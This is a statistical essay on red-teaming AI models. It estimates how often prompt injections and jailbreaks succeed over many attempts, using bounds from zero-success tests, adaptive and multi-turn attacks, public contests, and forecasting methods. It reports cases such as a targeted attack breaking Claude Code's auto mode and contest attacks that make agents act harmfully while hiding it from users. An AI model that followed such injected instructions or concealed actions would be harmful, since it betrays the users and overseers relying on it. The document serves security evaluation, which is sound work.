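Zhang and colleagues sent 100 randomly altered versions of each of 100 requests to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, both protected by SAGE, the self-check defence. No version of any request succeeded on either model. Their 95% interval for the share of requests that this attack can break goes up to 3.6%. (The rule of three gives 3% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.) With the same budget and defence, disguising the requests broke 22 of 100 on Qwen and 15 on Gemma, though only 8 and 1 of these yielded operationally useful detail. The 3.6% bound therefore applies only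 to random alterations.

A public challenge produced a longer run of failures. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it leak a secret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on p is 0.05%. If each person in effect sent one idea several times, the upper bound is 0.15%. If the emails used only 30 techniques, each of which either always works or never does, as many as 9.5% of the techniques available to such a crowd could work. Willison found the result encouraging about the training of recent models, but he still would not deploy a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

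### Zero in one setting and 78.6% in another

Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind that assistant, also had a 0% prompt injection success rate at 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without additional safeguards, VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. The 0% rate therefore can't be due to the model alone. Coding agents and computer-use agents take in different material and have different tools, and attackers write different injections for them.

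Claude Opus 5 has a similar pair of results, although the gap is much smaller. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. On Gray Swan's general benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The two results are compatible even if we ignore the differences between the tests. The 95% upper bound for 0 out of 129 is 2.3%, and a true rate of 2.0% would leave all 129 scenarios unbroken about 7% of the time.

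### The 0% result for Claude Code's auto mode

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Trajectory Labs built 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not see in advance, and ran each one ten times. A success would have meant irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded against two other Claude models. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent.

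The upper bound depends on how many independent tries the 720 runs contain.

| What counts as an independent try | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 720 | 0.42% |
| Each scenario, if repeats add nothing | 72 | 4.1% |
| Each technique, if the scenarios used only ten | 10 | 26% |

The 4.1% bound requires the scenarios to be independent, but not the ten repeats within each one. No scenario broke within ten runs, so 4.1% is an upper bound on P_10, which is at least as large as the average p. The 0.42% bound also requires independent repeats, and it's impossible to tell from 720 failures whether they were independent, because correlation is visible only when some runs succeed and others fail. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83% success rate corresponds to 42 successes, and their spread across scenarios could give a hint about the correlation. The repeats were nearly independent if the successes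 came from 42 different scenarios, and strongly correlated if they came from five.

Neither bound applies to an attacker who makes more attempts. The record is just compatible with a per-attempt success probability p of 0.42% in every scenario, and at that rate at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed in 34% of the scenarios.

The result also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison. Even with auto mode and its safeguards switched off, the attacks succeeded against the newer models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent runs would produce no success about half of the time even if auto mode blocked nothing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's post, Willison said he would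 love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

Nineteen days after the post, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported an attack that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi, designed the attack to see how the 0.00% would hold up against a targeted attempt. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three successes in five runs for the main version, and three in five and four in five for two configurations of a second version.

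Five runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% interval is 15% to 95%. But luck is an unlikely explanation for those successes. If the true rate were 4.1%, the upper bound that assumes the repeats added no information, three or more successes would occur in about one in 1,600 sets of five runs.

Both results can be correct, because they measure different attack distributions. Trajectory Labs estimated how often a set of prepared attacks succeeds, and wunderwuzzi measured how reliably one finished attack works. His figure leaves out any designs he may have discarded while developing it. Suppose one design in 200 works against Opus 5 in auto mode, and a working design succeeds 60% of the time. An attempt with a randomly chosen design then succeeds 0.3% of the time, which is below the bound of 0.42%. An attacker who has found the working design succeeds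 60% of the time.

The attack also shows why the failure rates of the two layers can't be multiplied. Attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time without auto mode, and the classifier missed 7% of Apollo's attacks. If the layers failed independently, an attack would get through both about once in 16,000 attempts. But neither layer is "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, so the same attack can defeat both, as wunderwuzzi's did in most of his runs.

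A measured zero is therefore valid only for the attack distribution that produced it. For auto mode, that distribution was 72 scenarios tuned on an older model and run against the software available in July 2026. Anthropic states that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Wunderwuzzi recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it. If the isolation has no flaw, it can reduce p to exactly zero for any harm that requires access to something outside the environment.

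## Attackers who spread their attempts or learn from failures

Unequal cases, near-copies and repeated answers all make N attempts worth fewer than N independent ones. But dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, making N_eff larger than N.

### Searching without repeats

Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 inputs for one case. Exactly one of them works, and it works every time. Each input is equally likely to be the right one, so a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker who picks from the list at random will repeat some inputs and miss others, and has only a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. An attacker who crosses out each failed input is certain to succeed by the thousandth attempt.

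| Attempts | Success without repeats | Success with random picks | N_eff without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 105 |
| 500 | 50% | 39.4% | 693 |
| 900 | 90% | 59.4% | 2,301 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | infinite |

Each input the attacker rules out makes the next attempt slightly more likely to succeed. After 500 failures, the working input is one of the remaining 500, so the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.2%. Two different inputs can't both work, so any two attempts have a correlation of −1/999. This correlation is tiny, but its effect adds up over the almost 125,000 pairs in 500 attempts.

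The advantage of crossing out failed attempts depends on the share f of the list that the attacker covers. The ratio of N_eff to N is about −ln(1 − f)/f, which is 1.05 for a tenth of the list, 1.39 for half and 2.56 for nine tenths. A request has far more possible wordings than anyone could send, so f stays close to zero and avoiding exact repeats gains almost nothing. An attacker choosing among 30 general approaches can cover most of the list, although one failed wording doesn't prove that an approach is useless. Crossing out works best against a system that always gives the same answer to the same input, because a single failure then rules out that input.

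### One case or any case

An attacker with a single target, such as one company's email assistant, depends on the probability of success, p, for that target. If that p is zero, weaknesses in other companies' assistants don't help. Other attackers will accept success against any target. For example, someone who plants instructions on hundreds of web pages may not care which agent obeys them.

Suppose that this second attacker makes one attempt on each of M cases, with success probabilities p_1 to p_M, and that the outcomes are independent. Then

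P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_M).

For a given average p̄, this probability is lowest when all the cases are equally breakable. To prove it, write q for each case's chance of surviving, 1 − p. Two numbers with sum s and difference d have the product (s² − d²)/4, so moving them closer together without changing their sum can't lower the product. If the q's are not all equal, at least one is below their average and one above it. Move these two towards each other until one of them equals the average. After at most M − 1 such steps, every q equals the average, 1 − p̄, and the product has never fallen. Therefore

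(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_M) ≤ (1 − p̄)^M,

and the chance of at least one success is at least 1 − (1 − p̄)^M. This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means.

The test with one easy case (p = 40%) and nine hard ones (p = 0.1%) shows how much the attacker's goal matters.

| Use of the attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All on one case picked at random | 10.8% | 18.6% |
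| Formula with p̄ = 4.09% | 34.1% | 98.5% |
| One on each case, a tenth of them easy | 40.5% | 99.4% |
| All on a case known to be easy | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Ten attempts spread over the ten cases are equivalent to about 12.4 independent attempts, while ten attempts on one random case are equivalent to only 2.7. Spreading does slightly better than the formula gives because the ten cases are known to include an easy one. If the attacker instead drew every case at random from a very large pool, each attempt would succeed with probability 4.09% and the formula would be exact.

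Spreading attempts also helps an attacker only if outcomes differ between cases. If the attacker tries one approach on 100 cases and it works on either nearly all of them or none, the 100 attempts amount to about one independent try.

### When p changes from one attempt to the next

An attacker who reads the replies can change the next attempt in response. Let p_k now be the probability that attempt k succeeds if all the earlier attempts have failed. The chance of at least one success is then

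P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_N).

This is exact for any attacker, and it reduces to the original formula when p_k never changes. Suppose p_k starts at 1% and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise it by one percentage point. Ten attempts then succeed with probability 43.5%, compared with 9.6% if p_k stayed at 1%, so they are equivalent to about 57 independent attempts at 1%.

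If p_k instead halves after every failure, because the attacker tries the best ideas first, the chance of success never exceeds 2%, even though every attempt has a p above zero. Success approaches certainty only if the sum of all the p_k grows without limit, as it does when p is constant.

For a randomly chosen case, p_k also falls as k increases, because the easy cases break first, leaving the harder ones. A measured success curve combines this effect with learning, which raises p_k, so N_eff can be below N even when the attacker is learning.

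An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the same number of independent attempts. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injections, most of them from live websites, against seven AI agents that browse the web. After each failure, an automated critic reviewed the agent's run and a generator revised the injection. Depending on the agent, the original injection succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the attacker succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41% within 64 attempts. Even at a 4.00% rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed only 92.7% of the time, so N_eff was above 64 for the most vulnerable agent. It was also above 64 for five others, but only about 18 for Claude Sonnet 5.

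Few of the original injections succeeded, so these values of N_eff are rough. The learning attacker also got much more feedback than an outsider would. A checking program reported which parts of the goal each attempt had missed, whereas someone who plants text on a web page may never find out whether an agent read it.

### Why a fixed set of attacks gives no upper bound

Developers often test a defence by replaying attacks that worked on earlier systems. The resulting curve describes an attacker who never adapts to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences with attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

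The table compares some results for a search program with those for one fixed attack from a public benchmark. The search program used feedback to revise its attacks and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The median covers only the scenarios that the search broke.

| Model | Added defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
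| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Marks untrusted text | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Classifier that filters inputs | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Second run to expose injections | 0% | 89% | 20 |

A fixed attack that scores 0% would give a forecast of 0% at every budget, far below what the search achieved. The two rows for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, also show that N_eff depends on the choice of first attempt. In both rows, the search had broken about half of the scenarios after 37 queries. Measured against the fixed attack, those queries were worth about 13 independent attempts in one row and 68 in the other, because the fixed attack was weaker in the second.

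Knowledge of the defence also raises p. Against the defence that uses a second run, the search succeeded 76% of the time on one model when it had no information about the defence and 95% of the time when it had a full description.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, and the search program had attacked 29 of the same scenarios. The search broke 69% of them, and in the wider experiments it usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Together, the human participants broke all 29. The best of the three participants who tried all 29 broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

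The human attackers' combined result pools many separate lines of attack, while the search followed a single line in each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect the search would do better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. If a second run also had a 69% chance of success on average, the two together would break between 69% and 90% of the scenarios, depending on how often the same scenarios resisted both. Learning from failures helps within a line of attack, but once that line stalls, starting over may work better than revising it again.

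### Attacks over several turns

An attacker can also adapt within a single conversation by answering a refusal instead of starting again. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could change the prompts from turn to turn.

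The last column of the table uses the N_eff formula to give the number of independent single prompts that would match the success rate of one multi-turn attack.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack | Equivalent single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
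| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 0.34 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 0.20 |

The last three models are Amazon's, and SC Media notes that they were the only ones more vulnerable to single prompts than to multi-turn attacks. A multi-turn attack on Nova Micro was equivalent to about a third of a single-prompt attempt. This may be because the Cisco team deliberately included prompts with high success rates in its collection, so a single prompt could be more effective than a conversation that built up gradually.

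The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the single prompts and the conversations used different material. Conley and Chang describe the design as comparative, not causal. The multi-turn rates are also less precise than the total of 6,986 attacks suggests, because those attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. For a rate near 25%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points if all the attacks on a model are independent, and about 9 if each conversation counts as one observation. Neither margin is large enough to explain the reversal on the Amazon models.

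An earlier Cisco study of eight models with downloadable weights found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

### What the public competitions counted

Public competitions come closest to showing what many determined people can do. In the 2025 contest that supplied the attacks for Gray Swan's benchmark, participants broke each of the 22 models on all 44 target behaviours, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports. They made 1.8 million attempts, an average of about 1,860 for each pairing of model and behaviour.

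Gray Swan's next large contest had a different result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 behaviours that counted towards the results, and 8.5% of their attempts succeeded. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 on only 13 of the 37, and 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded.

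If participants had spread those 12,000 attempts evenly, each behaviour would have received about 324. At a success rate of 0.5%, 324 independent attempts per behaviour would break 80% of the behaviours, or about 30. Participants actually broke 13, which corresponds to an N_eff of about 86. They broke far fewer behaviours than the formula predicts from their own success rate, even though they read every reply and could adapt. The calculation is rough because participants chose their own targets and probably neglected some behaviours.

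Total successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with steeper stretches for some models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these stretches began when participants discovered an effective approach and reused it. Many successes can fall on the same few behaviours, so the number of broken cases need not rise as steadily.

Participants sometimes reused attacks extensively. One submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked on 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. This kind of correlation helps an attacker who wants to break as many cases as possible, but it makes the attempts less varied for one who needs only a single success anywhere.

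Successful attacks also transferred between models, mostly from stronger to weaker ones. The 44 collected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore practise on one model to make a better first attempt on another, whose provider won't see the practice.

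The success rate per attempt differs from the share of environments an attacker breaks within a budget of attempts, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, and reported that 1.4% of individual attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its latest safeguards. Each bar in the company's chart covers about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. With 2,500 attempts, for example, there would be 25 environments and 35 successes. Those successes could all have come from one environment (4%) or been spread across all 25. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed everywhere, the attacker would break about 76% of the environments.

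### Is independence a safe lower estimate?

The independence formula gives a minimum success rate for the best possible attacker on a single case, if it uses that case's own p, because that attacker can always ignore feedback and draw a fresh attempt. Some people treat the formula as a cautious minimum because real attackers learn, but a particular attacker may use the feedback badly. With p̄, the formula can also exceed the true success rate by a wide margin, as the 13 broken behaviours on Opus 4.5 illustrate.

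Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this second point in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They gave an attacking language model ten turns to get a harmful answer to a request. After each turn, the attacker learned whether its attempt had got past a monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers ran this attack 20 times on each of 100 requests. If M of the 20 first turns succeeded on a request, they estimated the probability that at least one of T independent first turns would succeed as 1 − (1 − M/20)^T.

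Across the 100 requests, independent repeats did better than the learning attacker at every T above 1. Each request had its own estimate, so differences between requests can't explain the result. The estimate was also biased against the repeats, because it assigned zero chance of success at every T to any request with no first-turn success in 20 runs. Better attacker instructions raised the first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, but repeats still did better. The learning attacker came out ahead once it was shown three random successes and failures from other runs, but the margin was negligible.

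This is likely because each attempt in a run closely resembled the one before it, while a fresh start could produce a different idea. By contrast, the attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiment kept an archive of attempts grouped by strategy, favoured groups it had tested less, and periodically started over.

The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on how much each reply reveals. Suppose one input in a list of 1,000 works. If each failure reveals only that the input was wrong, the attacker may need all 1,000 attempts. If it also reveals whether the right input is earlier or later in the list, ten attempts are enough, because each one can halve the remaining list. The first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success either way, so the single-attempt success rate can't show how much an attacker will gain from learning. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) makes a stronger version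 of this point for the task of finding a hidden trigger in a compromised model. It constructs two problems with the same success rate and the same distribution of replies to each single query, but the best adaptive search needs more queries for one than for the other.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) proposes a rule for how feedback affects the number of queries an attacker needs. If each reply carries I bits of information about what the attacker needs to know, an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs about log2(1/ε)/I queries. For ε = 1%, that is 66 queries at 0.1 bits per reply and 664 at 0.01 bits. In their experiments on seven models, now outdated, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the probability of each word, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning.

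The rule describes how the number of queries scales and does not set a strict minimum. If one reply settles a yes-or-no question, one query is enough for any ε. Still, the adaptive attacks closely followed the predicted inverse relationship, but repeated paraphrasing, which ignored the replies, did not.

Assuming independent attempts therefore gives a plausible lower estimate of an attacker's chance of success on one case if the replies reveal what went wrong and the attacker has many distinct approaches to try. An attacker learns little from a service that returns the same bare refusal every time, and one who keeps revising a single failed idea may do worse than one who makes independent attempts.

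## Estimating the effective number of attempts from test records

A tester who records the outcome of every attempt can measure how far the attempts were from independent. The result is easy to misread because "effective number" has several meanings in statistics, and two of them can give values as different as 12 and 2 for the same test records.

### Three meanings of "effective number"

N_eff is the number of independent attempts, each succeeding at the measured single-attempt rate, that would succeed at least once in the same share of cases as the N actual attempts. It is related to the extremal index from extreme-value theory, the study of rare events such as floods and heat waves. Suppose a river is above its flood mark on a share p of days. If the days were independent, the river would stay below the mark for N days with probability (1 − p)^N. But floods last several days, so the true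 probability is closer to (1 − p)^(θN), where θ, the extremal index, is between 0 and 1. If the average flood lasts four days, θ is about a quarter. Similarly, if an attacker sends every text four times to a system that always treats identical texts identically, θ is a quarter and N_eff is a quarter of N.

For the river, θ is roughly the same over ten years as over a hundred, because this year's weather has almost no effect on the weather decades later. Attempts on one case stay correlated however many are made, because the thousandth has the same p as the first. So when p differs between cases, the ratio of N_eff to N keeps changing with the budget. In the Opus 4.5 test, it fell from 85% at ten attempts to 21% at a hundred.

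The Kish effective sample size, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, describes the precision of an average. Someone who interviews five members of one household learns less about a city than someone who interviews five strangers. Suppose that a tester makes N attempts on a randomly chosen case and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of successes is the sum of N individual variances, each p̄(1 − p̄), and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρ × p̄(1 − p̄). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the measured success rate:

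p̄(1 − p̄) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

With n independent attempts, the variance would be p̄(1 − p̄) / n. The two variances are equal when n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is the Kish formula. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.2, any number of attempts on one case is equivalent to at most five independent ones for this purpose.

The number of distinct attempts counts the different texts, answers or techniques in a test, so it misses any that did not occur. Alan Turing devised a method during the Second World War for estimating the chance that the next attempt will use a new technique, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The tester divides the number of techniques that occurred exactly once by the number of attempts. If 1,000 attempts used 40 techniques and 12 of those occurred once, the chance is about 1.2%. The reasoning is that if one attempt is removed from the record, its technique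 is new relative to the remaining attempts only if it occurred once, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 attempts.

The Good-Turing estimate holds only for further attempts from the same attack distribution, and it depends on which attempts the tester counts as different. If the tester counts every distinct text as different, the next randomly scrambled version of a request is almost certain to be new, even if a classifier treats all the versions alike.

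### Why the Kish figure gives the wrong chance of success

The Kish figure is not a reliable substitute for N in 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows the result of this substitution for p̄ = 5%, ρ = 0.2 and N = 100, where the Kish figure is 100 / 20.8, or 4.8. The first row has independent attempts for comparison, and the next two rows describe systems that actually have an average of 5% and a correlation of 0.2.

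| System or calculation | P_100 | N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, p = 5% in every case | 99.4% | 100 |
| In a fifth of cases all attempts share one outcome, in the rest they are independent | 80.5% | 31.9 |
| p varies between cases according to a Beta distribution | 49.5% | 13.3 |
| Formula with the Kish figure in place of N | 21.9% | 4.8 |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the conversion behind the Beta row. A Beta distribution has the required average and correlation if α = p̄(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)/ρ, here 0.2 and 3.8. Bay and Yearick also point out that the Kish formula is exact for an average but does not apply to the chance of at least one success.

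The variance of a sum depends only on how pairs of attempts are related, which ρ describes. The chance that all 100 attempts fail depends on the joint distribution of all 100, and many joint distributions have the same ρ. Even if attempts on each case are independent, an average p of 5% and a correlation of 0.2 are compatible with any P_100 from 20.8% to 98.3%. P_100 is lowest if 20.8% of cases have a p of 24% and the rest have a p of 0, and highest if about 1% of cases break on every attempt and the rest have a p of 4%.

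In this example, the Kish calculation gives a value near the bottom of the possible range. A developer who used it would therefore usually underestimate the attacker, and by a wide margin if the system resembled either of the two in the table.

### What the Kish figure does measure

Bay and Yearick applied the Kish formula to published records of two Llama 3 models attempting mathematics problems, with up to 10,000 answers per problem. Here each problem is a case and each correct answer is a success. The correlation between two answers to a randomly chosen problem was between 0.41 and 0.61, depending on the model and the set of problems. For estimating a model's average accuracy, 10,000 answers per problem were therefore only about as informative as two independent ones. In their worked example, with 256 answers per problem and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is also about two.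 A tester who treated the 256 answers as independent would report a margin of error about eleven times too narrow.

In the same records, the Kish figure badly underestimates the chance of at least one success. The smaller model answered 27% of the harder problems correctly on a single try, and 10,000 tries included a correct answer for 98% of them. By the N_eff formula, those 10,000 tries were equivalent to about 12 independent ones. The Kish figure was 2.1, which would predict at least one correct answer for 48% of the problems.

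Nearly all of this correlation came from differences between problems. Bay and Yearick checked this with another set of records, in which a small model answered 500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something about a session made the model better or worse at a given problem, its success rate on that problem would differ between sessions by more than expected by chance. Differences between sessions contributed a correlation of only about 0.0007.

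Adding cases therefore improves an estimate of p̄ much more than adding attempts per case. Suppose again that p̄ is 5% and ρ is 0.2. A test of 100 cases with 100 attempts on each has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Spreading the same 10,000 attempts over 1,000 cases, with ten on each, reduces the margin to 0.7 points. But a test with ten attempts per case can't measure P_100 directly, so the right design depends on whether the tester needs p̄ or P_100.

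The Kish formula also gives the number of independent votes to which a panel of judges is equivalent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. He counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

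The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes, the panel was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would give fewer than one such item. Kohli found between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes on two further sets of sentences or short stories. None of these tasks involved judging whether an answer was harmful, so the exact number of effective votes may not carry over to attack tests.

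Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. In Zhang and Martinez's *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven open models each judged ten times whether a proposed answer matched a reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Repeating the question averages out a judge's random variation but doesn't correct its consistent mistakes.

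### Calculating success rates from stored attempts

Testers often stop testing a case as soon as an attempt succeeds, which saves money but discards the information needed to estimate p for that case. A more useful record contains every attempt on every case, with the input, the answer, the verdict and the model's settings. A tester can use such a record to calculate P_N for every budget up to the number of attempts made.

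Suppose that a case has M stored attempts, of which k succeeded. Pick N of them at random. There are C(M, N) ways to do this, where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. The selection contains no success if all N come from the M − k failures, which can happen in C(M − k, N) ways. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

and P_N is the average of this over the cases. Feng and colleagues credit the formula to Mark Chen and colleagues (2021), who proposed it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If attempts on a case are interchangeable, each selection of N is as good as a fresh run of N attempts, so the estimate is correct on average.

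For a case with one success in 100 attempts, the formula gives 10% at N = 10, 50% at N = 50 and 100% at N = 100. At N = 100, the estimate is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise, so estimates for budgets close to M are noisy. The formula doesn't work for N above M.

A common alternative is to take each case's measured rate, k/M, as its p and calculate 1 − (1 − k/M)^N. This gives an estimate for any budget, but it is badly wrong for hard cases. A case with a p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. Its measured rate is then zero, so its estimated chance of success is zero at any budget, although 1,000 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

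Random selection from the record must also match what the attacker does. If the tester sent ten texts ten times each, a random 20 of the 100 attempts would usually include most of the ten texts, whereas an attacker might send only two texts ten times each. To estimate this attacker's success rate, the tester should pick two texts at random and use all the answers to each. If the attacker learns from failures, the order of attempts matters, so random selection is wrong. The tester then needs several separate runs on each case and can count how many runs had succeeded by the Nth attempt.

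N_eff is calculated from P_N and P_1. The best estimate of P_1 is the average of k/M over all cases, because it uses every attempt instead of only the first on each case. N_eff is sensitive to errors in P_1. If P_100 is 63%, a P_1 of 4.0% gives an N_eff of 24, while a P_1 of 5.5% gives 18.

The record can also be used to make a Good-Turing estimate of how fast P_N is still rising. The Nth attempt breaks a case for the first time with probability p(1 − p)^(N−1). The probability of exactly one success in N attempts is N times as large, because the success could fall on any of them. The share of cases that broke exactly once, divided by N, therefore estimates how much the Nth attempt added to P_N. If 10% of cases broke exactly once in 100 attempts, the hundredth attempt added about 0.1 percentage points. If only 0.2% did, it added about 0.002 points, and the curve had nearly levelled off by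 the end of the test.

### Forecasting success at larger budgets

To go beyond the number of attempts made, a tester has to assume something about the distribution of p between cases. Feng and colleagues assume a Beta distribution, which makes the unbroken share fall as a power law. For given values of α and β, the probability of k successes in n attempts on a randomly chosen case is

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

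where B(x, y) stands for Γ(x)Γ(y) / Γ(x + y). This is called the beta-binomial distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed results over all the cases gives the likelihood of the whole record, and a computer searches for the α and β that make it largest. A case with no successes enters as a case whose p is probably small, whereas fitting a Beta distribution to the measured rates would treat its p as exactly zero. Cases may also have different numbers of attempts, though Feng and colleagues' forecasts were somewhat less accurate when they did. In their simulation with 159 cases, 50 attempts on each gave almost the same estimates as 1,000.

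Their preferred forecast starts from the measured P_n and uses only α from the fit:

P_N ≈ 1 − (1 − P_n) × (n/N)^α.

If 26.4% of cases are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 26.4% × 0.1^0.4, or 10.5% unbroken. A Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 also leaves 26.4% unbroken after 100 attempts, and its exact figure for 1,000 is 10.6%.

Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. They forecast P_1,000 from 100 attempts per request and then measured it. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that puts each request's measured rate into the formula. Their introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors they list average 1.66. The error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 with 200.

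The errors look larger as shares of unbroken requests. The table shows four of the twelve combinations, all attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attack and judge | Unbroken after 1,000 attempts | Forecast from 100 | Forecast from measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text generator, first judge | 24.8% | 25.7% | 36.6% |
| Random character changes, first judge | 7.4% | 10.6% | 22.8% |
| Random character changes, second judge | 11.4% | 17.5% | 33.0% |
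| Automatic rewriting, first judge | 0.03% | 0.29% | 2.5% |

The forecast in the last row is off by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but it overstates the number of surviving requests roughly tenfold. Nine of the twelve forecasts put P_1,000 too low and two put it too high. The forecasts should err in this direction if the unbroken share falls faster than a power law, as *Escaping Alignment* argues.

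Biroli's log-normal law was more accurate than the Beta law at budgets beyond those used for the fit. Its average error in the base-10 logarithm of the unbroken share was 0.09 (a factor of 1.2) on both of his main models, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 for the Beta law.

How the fit handled requests that never broke mattered as much as the choice of law. When Biroli counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed, his law was off by a factor of about 1.05 if the fit included those requests. When he fitted each request separately and dropped those with fewer than three successes, the same law was off by a factor of 1.5 on one model and 1.7 on the other, worse than the Beta law on both.

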